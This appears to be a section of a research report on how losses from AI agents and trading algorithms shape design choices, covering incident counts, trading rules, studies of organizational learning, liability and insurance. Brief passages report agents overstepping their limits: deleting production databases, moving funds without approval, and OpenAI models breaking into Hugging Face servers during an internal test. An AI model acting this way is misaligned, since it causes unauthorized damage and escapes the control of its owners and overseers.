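Lists of incidents describe actual events, but they are incomplete. Halamish and Tokarev used a language model and then manual review to narrow 7,246 public reports, dated September 2023 to May 2026, to 344 incidents relevant to businesses. In 188 of these, an AI system caused harm with no attacker involved. They count 137 incidents of real damage, including 65 deletions and 19 cases of financial harm. They write that in all 19 financial cases, the agent had no spending limit and nothing to stop a loop.

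The totals are rough. The study's three main categories add up to 218 incidents, not 188, and its chart shows 10 cases of financial harm where the text has 19. In one of its examples, an agent moved about 1,446 units of a dollar-linked cryptocurrency between two of a user's accounts without approval, but the user still had the money. Halamish and Tokarev warn that public reports overrepresent dramatic accidents and that quiet data errors are almost certainly undercounted.

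An incident's entry may also be out of date. The OECD runs a monitor that collects news of AI incidents. Its AI-written summary of the PocketOS accident, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the data. The first reports of an accident usually get the most attention, and the entry may never include a later recovery. Whether a loss is permanent matters for judging whether it could ruin anyone. According to Vanlightly's *Remediation*, an essay on repairing the damage that agents do, the same deletion can be recoverable or final depending on whether somebody made a copy beforehand.

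Incidents inside AI companies are even harder to compare with customers' losses. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that during an internal test its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*).

The number of agents in use is also unknown. Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases from January through November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they attribute to companies letting agents work unattended. But if reports tripled while the number of working agents grew tenfold, reports per agent would have fallen by 70 percent. To find out whether losses are driving out any design, researchers would need to know how many agents of each design were running before and after the losses, and what their owners had told them to do. Developers could supply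 some of this from their usage records, but incident lists would not show that a warehouse owner had changed an agent's instructions from "as much as possible" to "500 units".

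## What organizations changed after costly failures

Owners' responses to losses are better documented in trading than in the use of AI agents, because regulators have written detailed rules for trading algorithms and inspected the firms that run them. Researchers have also measured how space-launch organizations, railroads, airlines and banks performed after disasters. Trading firms have clearly added guardrails, but there is much less evidence that organizations of any kind scaled back their goals.

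### Limits on orders in the US, Korea and Europe

In November 2010, nearly two years before Knight's router failed, the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted the Market Access Rule for brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) illustrates the danger with a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20 a share. If the broker takes two minutes to notice, the algorithm will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

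The rule requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach the exchange. The broker's system must reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital limit. It must also reject orders with an implausible price or size and orders that seem to be duplicates. The system has to count orders toward the limits as the broker sends them, before they trade, because a fast program can build up a large exposure quickly. Each broker chooses its own limits, and its chief executive must certify the controls every year.

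Most of the rule took effect in July 2011. The SEC postponed the credit and capital limits until November 30, according to FindKnowDo's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2011). The full rule had been in force for eight months when Knight lost its $460 million. The SEC later found that Knight had broken the rule, so a legal duty to have risk controls was not enough to make a large firm put them on a router that needed them.

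South Korea changed its rules after HanMag's failure. Under the FSC's 2014 plan, the Korea Exchange could cancel trades that threatened settlement even if the other side objected, and whoever made the error would pay a punitive commission. The plan also barred futures and options orders priced too far from the latest trade, a limit that would probably have stopped most of HanMag's orders.

According to Yoon's *KRX to cancel 'fat finger' trading errors*, the rescue scheme that followed covers errors costing at least 10 billion won, and the exchange later planned a similar scheme for shares. HanMag's loss was more than four times that minimum, but a loss of 9 billion won would not have qualified, even though it would have taken almost half the firm's equity. Canceling trades also weakens the pressure that losses put on designs, though the commission restores some of it.

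The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6, covers a trading algorithm from its first test to its shutdown. It has applied since January 2018, and the UK kept its rules after leaving the EU. A firm must test an algorithm away from live trading and, before deploying it, set limits on its orders, its positions and the number of exchanges it uses. Every year the firm must also test whether its systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months.

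Once the algorithm is trading, the firm must block orders that exceed set limits on price, value or size, and staff must get an alert within five seconds of unexpected activity. The firm must also have a kill switch that can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders on every exchange. But a kill switch cannot reverse completed trades, and Knight's losses came from shares it had already bought or sold short.

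Another control in RTS 6 might have stopped Knight's router much sooner. It disables a system after a strategy has repeated a preset number of times, and the system stays off until a designated employee turns it back on. With a sensible limit, Knight would have taken losses on a few seconds of trading instead of 45 minutes.

### What regulators found inside trading firms

Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago interviewed more than 30 people and companies involved in high-speed trading, including trading firms, brokers, exchanges and software vendors. Their *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012), published two months after Knight's accident, reports that out-of-control algorithms were more common than the researchers had expected. Two thirds of the firms trading their own money had experienced at least one, as had every exchange and two of the four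 clearing brokers, which guarantee their customers' trades.

Like the surveys about AI agents, these interviews missed any firms that had already closed. But so many surviving firms reported a runaway algorithm that such accidents probably ruin few of the firms that have them.

Many firms had also left gaps in their safeguards on purpose. Most of the trading firms that built their own systems applied fewer checks to some strategies, because each check slows the order. Some clearing brokers relied entirely on the exchanges' controls, which did not necessarily stop every bad order. One exchange told the researchers that it could detect a runaway algorithm that moved prices sharply but not one that slowly built up a position.

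Competition can therefore work against guardrails. A trading firm that skips a check may win slightly more trades every day, while the accident the check would have prevented might not happen for years. Until then, the firm earns more and has more money to expand. People interviewed at every level of the industry said they were looking to regulators to set and enforce standards for these controls. A firm loses less by adding a slow check if its rivals must add one too.

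New guardrails can also introduce new faults. One firm added more checks after an algorithm ran out of control, but a later fix to the faulty code contained a bug that sent a second algorithm out of control. A few firms told the researchers that they deploy new strategies within minutes by adjusting old code.

In 2018, as the European rules came into force, the UK's market regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, reported in *Algorithmic Trading Compliance in Wholesale Markets* that all the firms it had reviewed had the main types of pre-trade control, but the quality varied widely. For instance, a basic message limit capped orders for the whole day, while a better one set a separate cap for each 15 minutes or each share. A firm that normally sends 26,000 orders spread evenly over a trading day of six and a half hours sends about 1,000 every 15 minutes. A daily cap of 50,000 would let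 a faulty program send all 50,000 in the first minute, but a 15-minute cap of 2,000 would stop it after 2,000.

The FCA found that some firms had set their limits so far above normal trading levels that the limits would rarely have stopped anything. Others kept no formal record of incidents, which makes it difficult to learn from them. Some firms had no reliable way to identify which of their activities counted as algorithmic trading.

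The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covers ten firms, large and small, that trade their own money, and reports that all ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran these checks on their own servers so that an order breaching a limit could not leave the firm. Firms also introduced algorithms slowly, starting with small pilot trades, and their self-assessments had improved since 2018.

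Testing was weaker. Some firms' simulations were unsophisticated or covered too few market conditions, and some firms that used another company's algorithm had a poor understanding of how it had been developed. At some firms it was unclear who was responsible for a control, and some compliance staff knew too little about the technology to challenge the traders. The FCA asked two firms for formal assurances (attestations) that they would make progress, according to its response to a public request for information, *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

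Compared with the Chicago Fed's interviews, these results suggest that guardrails have spread and improved. But the two studies covered different countries and questions, and the FCA checked compliance with its rules instead of counting runaway algorithms. Ten firms are also too few to establish how common any weakness is. Since the law required these controls, the FCA's findings cannot show how many firms would have adopted them just from seeing what happened to Knight.

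### Objectives without a ceiling

None of these rules or reviews requires or recommends that firms limit what their algorithms aim for. The FCA expects firms to keep an inventory of their algorithms that includes each one's objective, and by 2025 many firms had detailed inventories. But a firm can meet this expectation by listing an objective with no upper limit, such as "earn the difference between buying and selling prices."

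The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) takes the same approach. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) defines a strategy as decision logic that "autonomously pursues a defined trading objective," and gives market making and arbitrage as examples. The objective must be defined, but it doesn't need a stopping point. ESMA expects firms to use "hard blocks," which are limits that traders cannot override on their own, and lets each firm set their levels.

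Position limits do not limit what a trading program is trying to do either. A program that may hold at most 1,000 contracts can still buy and sell them whenever it finds a profit. Like the warehouse's card limit, a position limit restrains the program only until somebody raises it.

One of ESMA's recommendations comes closer to a bounded design. When an algorithm splits a large order into smaller ones, ESMA expects the firm to check that their total does not exceed the original, so that the algorithm cannot get stuck in a loop. Knight's router had lost this check. However, the check only helps when an order already has a target, and it does not supply one to a program without it. The recommendation is also part of non-binding guidance. ESMA issued it more than thirteen years after Knight's accident, following a review prompted by the 2022 crash in Nordic share prices.

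Regulators have a plausible reason not to restrict the aims of trading algorithms. The FCA describes algorithmic trading firms as a major source of liquidity, which makes it easier for others to buy and sell. A market maker that stopped for the day after earning a set profit would be less useful to other investors, and it might stop when they needed it most. Order limits reduce the danger without giving up this liquidity.

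### Rockets, railroads, airlines and banks

Inspectors can see which controls a firm has, but not whether those controls reduce accidents. Several statistical studies measure accidents directly. The best known, *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010), covers organizations that launch satellites and spacecraft. Launches suit this research because failures are expensive and hard to hide.

Madsen and Desai's data covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426, or about 9 percent, failed. strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure* summarizes the results. Organizations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than those with none on record, and they learned more from failures than from successes. Madsen and Desai estimated that after a year, organizations kept 89 percent of what they had learned from a failure but only 34 percent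 of what they had learned from a success.

If knowledge kept fading at those rates, the benefit of a failure would halve in about six years and the benefit of a success in less than eight months. A guardrail written into software would stay in place unless someone removed it. The habit of checking that it works might still fade, and Knight, for example, left its broken counter untested for seven years.

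The size of a failure also seems to affect how much an organization changes. In 2002 a piece of foam insulation came off the space shuttle Atlantis during launch, but the mission succeeded and NASA investigated only briefly. The next year the same problem destroyed Columbia and killed its crew of seven. Investigators then went through 30,000 documents, conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes to NASA's operations, communications and management. According to strategy+business, Madsen and Desai found that organizations learn little from small failures and near misses. If trading firms behave similarly, a string of small losses may change them less than one blowup of the same total size.

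Joel Baum and Kristina Dahlin (2007) examined the accident costs of American freight railroads, comparing each railroad's accident rate with a target based on its own past and other railroads' results. Railroads far from the target seemed to learn more from other companies' accidents, and those close to it more from their own. Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Ni Sullivan (2002) found that American airlines had fewer accidents when earlier accidents had varied causes, probably because varied causes led investigators to look deeper than blaming the pilot. The benefit was mainly to airlines with a narrow range of operations.

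Ji-Yub Kim and Anne Miner (2007) found that other banks' failures and near-failures both helped American commercial banks survive. This matters for automated systems because competitors can learn from a blowup that ruins the firm responsible.

| Study | Organizations | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Madsen and Desai | Space-launch organizations | Whether a launch failed |
| Baum and Dahlin | Railroads | Accident cost per mile operated |
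| Haunschild and Sullivan | Airlines | Accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures |
| Kim and Miner | Banks | Whether a bank survived |

### A method that finds lessons in random data

Some of this apparent learning may come from the statistics. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) examine a common way of measuring it, which estimates the chance of failure from an organization's past record:

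chance of failure = *α* + *β*₁ × (past successes) + *β*₂ × (past failures)

Bennett and Snyder tested the method on a sequence of 1,000 randomly generated outcomes with a constant 1 percent chance of failure, so no learning could occur. The method still produced a statistically significant *β*₂ of −0.031. Taken literally, this means each failure lowered the risk of another by 3.1 percentage points, which is impossible when the risk is only 1 percent.

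The error comes from the way the data divide into runs. Suppose a launch company's 20th and 55th rockets fail. The launches made with exactly one past failure on record are then 34 successes followed by a failure. Because the failure always comes at the end of such a run, when the number of successes is highest, the method tends to overestimate how much successes raise the risk of failure. The true risk never rises, so the estimates offset this false increase with a false drop in risk after each failure.

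A second problem makes the results look more certain than they are. The difference between the success and failure counts drifts over time without settling around any level, so the usual significance test is not valid. The test should give a false alarm in 5 percent of random data sets, but when Bennett and Snyder repeated the exercise 1,000 times, it did so in roughly half of the cases or more.

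They list the launch, railroad and airline studies among those that used similar methods. They did not reanalyze those studies' data, and extra variables or a different form of the equation can reduce the problem. Madsen and Desai's model, for example, allows older experience to count for less, which might help. Their result may still be correct, but it is weaker evidence than the large sample suggests.

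Bennett and Snyder then applied a different method to liver transplants, checking whether the result of one operation predicted the results of the next few. The method detected learning in simulated data that contained it and none in random data. In the transplant records, they found little sign of learning from failure, and in some versions of the analysis a failure made another one more likely. This suggests that learning is less automatic than the earlier studies imply, though surgery differs too much from trading software for the result to show that trading firms fail to learn.

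*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* cites the management researcher Amy Edmondson, who asked executives how many of their organizations' failures deserved blame. They usually said 2 to 5 percent, but estimated that their organizations treated 70 to 90 percent as blameworthy. Employees who expect blame have good reason not to report a failure, so the organization may never learn from it.

Selection can also look like learning. Suppose ten launch companies have each had one failure. Five of them fail in 5 percent of launches and the other five in 20 percent. If the five riskier companies close, the group's average failure rate drops from 12.5 to 5 percent, even though no company has improved.

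### Safer operation or a smaller ambition

Even if organizations do learn from failures, the outcomes in these studies are not enough to tell whether they changed their aims or added guardrails. A railroad can lower its accident cost per mile by installing better brakes and signals, which are guardrails, or by giving up its fastest services, which may reflect a smaller ambition.

Dividing accidents by miles or departures can even hide the change that matters here, an organization's decision to do less. If a railroad decided it was large enough and cut its traffic in half, its accident costs would probably fall by about half, but its cost per mile would stay the same and the study would show no learning. Conversely, if a launch organization took on only easy missions, its failure rate would fall and it would seem to have learned to build better rockets.

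Trading firms have more useful records. ESMA expects them to date, approve and record every material change to an algorithm, and its list of possible changes separates decision rules from risk controls such as thresholds and kill switches. If a firm recorded only new thresholds after a loss, that would show it had added guardrails. A change to the decision rules would be harder to interpret, because a firm can rewrite how a program chooses prices without changing the program's purpose. The inventory of objectives would help show whether the purpose had changed. Supervisors can ask for these documents, but firms don't publish them, and the FCA's reviews don't compare firms' algorithms before and after a loss.

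### The hot stove effect

A firm may also switch to a bounded design even if its preferences haven't changed. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Jerker Denrell and James March (2001) described how this could happen through the *hot stove effect*, named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, nor on a cold one. People and organizations tend to repeat what has worked and avoid what has hurt them. If they avoid an option after an unlucky first result, they learn nothing more about it, so their bad impression lasts. If the first result was lucky, they keep using the option and eventually see its bad results too, which corrects their impression.

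Suppose the open-ended purchasing agent earns the warehouse $60,000 in nine quarters out of ten and loses $340,000 in the other, for an average gain of $20,000 a quarter. The 500-unit agent earns $10,000 every quarter. The owner knows the 500-unit agent's average but not the open-ended agent's. The owner starts with the open-ended agent and keeps it as long as its average so far is at least $10,000.

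If the first loss comes in the third quarter, the average falls to about −$73,000 and the owner switches. The average then stays there, because the owner never runs the open-ended agent again. If the first loss comes in the tenth quarter, the average is still $20,000 and the owner carries on. Owners switch if their first loss comes in any of the first seven quarters, which would happen to about 52 percent of them. Those owners would end up with the less profitable agent, even though they wanted the highest average profit throughout.

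Bounded agents would spread after losses, as the selection argument predicts. But the owners' ambitions would be unchanged, and they would go back to the open-ended agent if they learned its true average. Switching to bounded agents would be a mistake only for owners who could afford the occasional loss. The first bad quarter could ruin an owner with $300,000 in reserve, who would be sensible to avoid the open-ended agent even with full information.

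The effect is weaker when people can see others' results. If a vendor published the combined results of 1,000 warehouses with independent losses, the average for a single quarter would usually be within about $8,000 of the true $20,000, and few owners would be misled for long. If one fault could hit all the warehouses at once, the combined results for a quarter would be no more reliable than one owner's. Zillow can no longer learn from its own purchases whether better forecasts would have made home buying profitable, but it can watch Opendoor's results.

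Guardrails also keep some owners from giving up on an aggressive design. Suppose a spending cap limits the loss in a bad quarter to $100,000 and leaves the good quarters unchanged. An owner would then switch immediately after a first loss only if it came in the first three quarters, which would happen to about 27 percent of owners. The cap therefore nearly halves the number who abandon the open-ended agent after their first loss, and those who keep it learn that it earns an average of $44,000 a quarter with the cap.

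## Who pays for the losses

A blowup can discourage a design only if the people who choose it bear enough of the loss. The warehouse owners in the last example paid for every loss themselves, but real owners often do not. For example, other brokers covered part of HanMag's debts through a shared fund, and Amazon canceled most of the bill for the agent that scanned a hobby network.

Suppose the open-ended purchasing agent still earns $60,000 in nine quarters out of ten but now loses $640,000 in the other. It loses $10,000 a quarter on average, so an owner who bears the whole loss would do better with the 500-unit agent, which earns $10,000. If suppliers and customers bear $400,000 of the loss in each bad quarter, the owner of the open-ended agent gains $30,000 a quarter on average and has good reason to keep it, although the total loss is the same.

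### Harm larger than the firm

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzes accidents that cost more than the firm responsible can pay. Suppose a firm with $10 million in assets uses a risky design that has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year. But the firm cannot lose more than it has, so it pays at most $100,000 a year on average. If the design adds $500,000 to its annual profit, the firm gains at least $400,000 a year on average by using it.

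An accident would still ruin the firm, so market selection would eventually remove some firms like it. But in any one year, about 99 out of 100 of these firms would have no accident and would keep the extra profit.

The firm also has too little reason to take precautions. If it spends *x* on care, the probability of an accident is *p*(*x*), the harm is *h* and the firm's assets are *y*, the best level of care for society minimizes

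*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*

but a firm that cares only about its average result minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*. In the example, *y* is one hundredth of *h*, so the firm gives the accident one hundredth of the weight it deserves.

Whether a firm pays also depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, it pays for any harm it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. The table shows what happens if a guardrail costs $80,000 a year and halves the chance of an accident.

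| | No guardrail | With guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an accident | 1% | 0.5% |
| Expected harm | $10 million | $5 million |
| Firm's expected cost under strict liability | $100,000 | $130,000 |
| Firm's expected cost under negligence, if the guardrail counts as proper care | $100,000 | $80,000 |

The guardrail prevents $5 million of expected harm, but under strict liability the firm saves money by leaving it out. Under negligence the firm installs it, because a firm that takes proper care isn't liable. For this reason, Shavell finds that limited assets distort firms' precautions less under negligence than under strict liability.

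However, a negligence rule gives a firm no reason to do more than the law requires. Suppose a bounded design would eliminate the remaining risk but reduce profit by $1 million a year. A firm with the guardrail already owes nothing for the remaining $5 million of expected harm, so the change would not reduce its liability. Under strict liability, a firm with well over $1 billion in assets would make the change. If courts judge companies by whether their guardrails were adequate, even rich companies may have little legal reason to limit what their agents aim for.

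### When insurance makes firms more careful

An insurer that covered the full $1 billion would have to charge $10 million a year for the expected harm, ignoring its other costs. That premium equals everything the firm owns. If a bounded design reduced the annual risk to one in 100,000, the premium would fall to $10,000, and the firm would have a strong reason to switch.

But the firm would not buy this insurance voluntarily, because 99 percent of the premium would cover harm the firm would never have to pay for. A government could require the insurance, as most American states do for car owners, or require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such rules may shut out some low-asset firms that ought to be allowed to operate.

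Compulsory insurance makes firms more careful only if insurers can observe their precautions. If every firm pays the same premium, a fully insured firm gains nothing from taking precautions, and in Shavell's 1986 model it takes none. He expects insurers to reward safety devices that they can check easily, and to have more difficulty checking behavior, such as how well a company trains its staff.

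An inspector can test an agent's spending cap by trying to exceed it. The agent's aim is harder to check, because its past orders may not show whether it stopped at its target or at the cap.

### Responsibility for what an agent does

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), says companies are responsible for what their agents do. At a Reuters event on September 25, 2026, he compared agents to tools and said nobody asks what to do about a tool that does what someone told it to do. Zweifel-Keegan reports the remarks in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* and calls them the clearest message yet from an administration official on liability for agents. According to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026), Ferguson's warning covers businesses that use agents as well as those that develop them.

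A Canadian tribunal had already taken a similar view when it made Air Canada honor a discount that the airline's customer-service chatbot had invented, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. Rosehana Amin, a partner at the law firm Clyde & Co, also describes AI as a tool and expects the company that deploys an agent to be responsible for what the agent tells people, according to Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI*.

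Ferguson's position is not a court ruling, and it leaves open how a developer, a software vendor and a customer should divide a loss. US hacking law also has a gap, because the main statute applies to a person who "intentionally" gains access to a computer, and a company may not have intended its agent to break into anything. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws are poorly suited to agents for this reason, Zweifel-Keegan reports.

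Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules to keep AI safe, but that experts doubt existing US law covers agents that act outside their instructions. Speakers at an October discussion covered by Keith (2026) in *Panel* raised the same doubt. If they are right, the victims of some accidents will be unable to win a lawsuit against anyone, and those losses will put little legal pressure on the companies that chose the agents' design.

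### Contracts that return the loss to the customer

Software contracts commonly cap what the supplier owes a business customer, often at the fees paid over the previous year. Suppose the warehouse pays $12,000 a year for its purchasing agent, and a fault in the agent costs it $500,000. Under such a cap, the supplier would owe at most $12,000, and the warehouse would bear almost 98 percent of the loss.

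Whether the cap weakens the pressure for a safer design depends on who made the mistake. If the customer told the agent to buy as much as possible, the cap leaves the loss with the customer, who can change that instruction. But if the supplier trained the agent to keep trying after every failure, most of the loss still falls on the customer, who cannot retrain it. The customer can add a guardrail or cancel the contract, but the supplier will notice only if enough customers leave.

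A liability cap does not normally bind people who never signed the contract. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, Anthropic warned investors in its 2026 prospectus that agents acting for users could expose it to large and unpredictable claims, and that the protection from its contracts is uncertain. Claims from outsiders could therefore give developers a stronger reason to change their agents than customers' losses do.

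Shavell's analysis suggests that holding a supplier liable for harm its customer cannot pay for reduces risk if the supplier has assets of its own and can control what the customer does. A large AI developer usually has far more money than a small customer and controls how the model is trained, but it has less control over the instructions and access that the customer gives the agent.

### Insurers' exclusions and new policies

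Many business insurance policies neither include nor exclude AI losses, which insurers call "silent" cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, estimates that more than 90 percent of insurers' AI exposure is silent and that insurers have mostly not priced it. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports the estimate and notes that some people in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of an effort to sell new policies. Under silent cover, an owner may pay the same premium for a risky agent as for a safe one.

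The insurers AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American asked US regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI claims, according to a Financial Times report cited by S&P Global. Futurism's *Mind Your P's and C's* explains that they feared claims running into billions of dollars. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the US, issued a form that lets insurers exclude some injuries and property damage caused by generative AI from general liability policies, as Insurance Business reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*.

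Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* warns that other kinds of insurance policy are changing separately, so a company may find that none of its policies covers a particular loss. Courts have not yet settled how broadly the exclusions apply, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. An owner who has lost cover pays more of the losses from the next blowup, which should encourage caution if the owner can afford to pay and knows the cover is gone.

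Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their policy wording instead of adding exclusions, according to the Reuters report *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Claims Journal, 2026). QBE, for example, covers losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Cases with no attacker or stolen password are harder, such as that of the accounting agent that ran up a $50,000 bill and had permission to use the databases it disrupted.

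Other insurers sell policies written for AI. Claims Journal reports that Armilla AI, Munich Re's AiSure and AXA XL cover specific risks such as false outputs and models that perform worse than promised. AIUC combines insurance for agents with audits and a safety framework called AIUC-1, according to Fortune (2025).

In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that insurers were preparing for multimillion-dollar claims over out-of-control agents, according to a summary on the Chinese financial site 金融界, *英媒称保险公司正准备应对因AI代理“失控”而引发的数百万美元索赔* (2026). After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, insurers and their lawyers began examining who would pay if such incidents led to lawsuits. Insurance executives said that the heads of AI companies might also be sued over their models' actions, and that directors' and officers' insurance might have to pay. Such lawsuits would pressure the people who approve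 designs, but if the insurance paid, much of the cost would shift to insurers.

### Losses that strike many customers at once

According to aicentral, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could absorb a single loss of $400 million or $500 million but not thousands of claims at once. Insurance pools losses. As long as those losses are independent, even accurately priced insurance can help an aggressive design spread, as pooling did in the population models.

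Some insurers are discussing exclusions for events in which a single AI model or platform causes losses at many organizations, according to Claims Journal. Under such an exclusion, insurance would still help owners pay for ordinary accidents but not for shared failures, which are the most likely to eliminate a design. Owners who had relied on the insurance might also hold too little cash to survive a shared failure.

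Developers cannot insure themselves fully either. EconoFact cites a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had been unable to buy as much cover as it might need for lawsuits, and says that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. The developer and its investors, who have some influence over the design, would then bear the loss, though investors would lose no more than they had put in. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's IPO filing warned investors that catastrophic AI losses could exceed insurance capacity. After a catastrophe that large, even a rich developer could be unable to pay the damages it owed.

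### What the terms reward

IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* reports that insurers have begun to consider a company's AI practices when deciding whether to offer cover, but have no standard approach yet. Chubb, a large insurer, expects liability claims to focus increasingly on governance and oversight. It also lists questions for brokers to discuss with clients, including how much evidence of board oversight insurers expect.

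Li, an actuary, explains in *The new liability surface of AI agents* that thin records and unpredictable behavior make agents hard to insure. Ferguson says that "audit trails tell the real story," and Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies will need logs of who authorized a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits the company enforced. An owner can meet these expectations by keeping logs, capping spending and requiring human approval, while still telling the agent to buy as much as possible.

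Insurers founded the US National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and state and local governments usually adopt the model safety codes that private bodies write, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. These codes made buildings safer without limiting how much their owners tried to produce in them. Insurers could spread guardrails for agents in the same way.

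One exclusion under discussion might unintentionally favor bounded aims. Claims Journal reports that some insurers may refuse to treat a loss as a cyber event if the agent was "acting as designed" when it made a costly decision. An open-ended purchasing agent that buys 50,000 units is doing what its owner asked, so a cyber policy might not cover the loss. If the 500-unit agent bought 50,000 because its count failed, the owner could argue that it malfunctioned. But the exclusion would also apply to a bounded agent that correctly carried out a disastrous order, as Citigroup's algorithm did, and a malfunction alone might not qualify as a cyber event.

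None of the distinctions that insurers described to Reuters depends on whether an agent's aim has a stopping point, and neither does Ferguson's position. It is unclear whether any insurer charges less for a bounded aim or whether any court has given weight to one. An insurer that wanted to reward a bounded aim could test for it by raising the agent's spending limit in a simulation and checking whether its orders grew. The insurer would have to repeat the test whenever the owner changed the instructions or the developer updated the model, which would cost more than checking that a spending cap still works.
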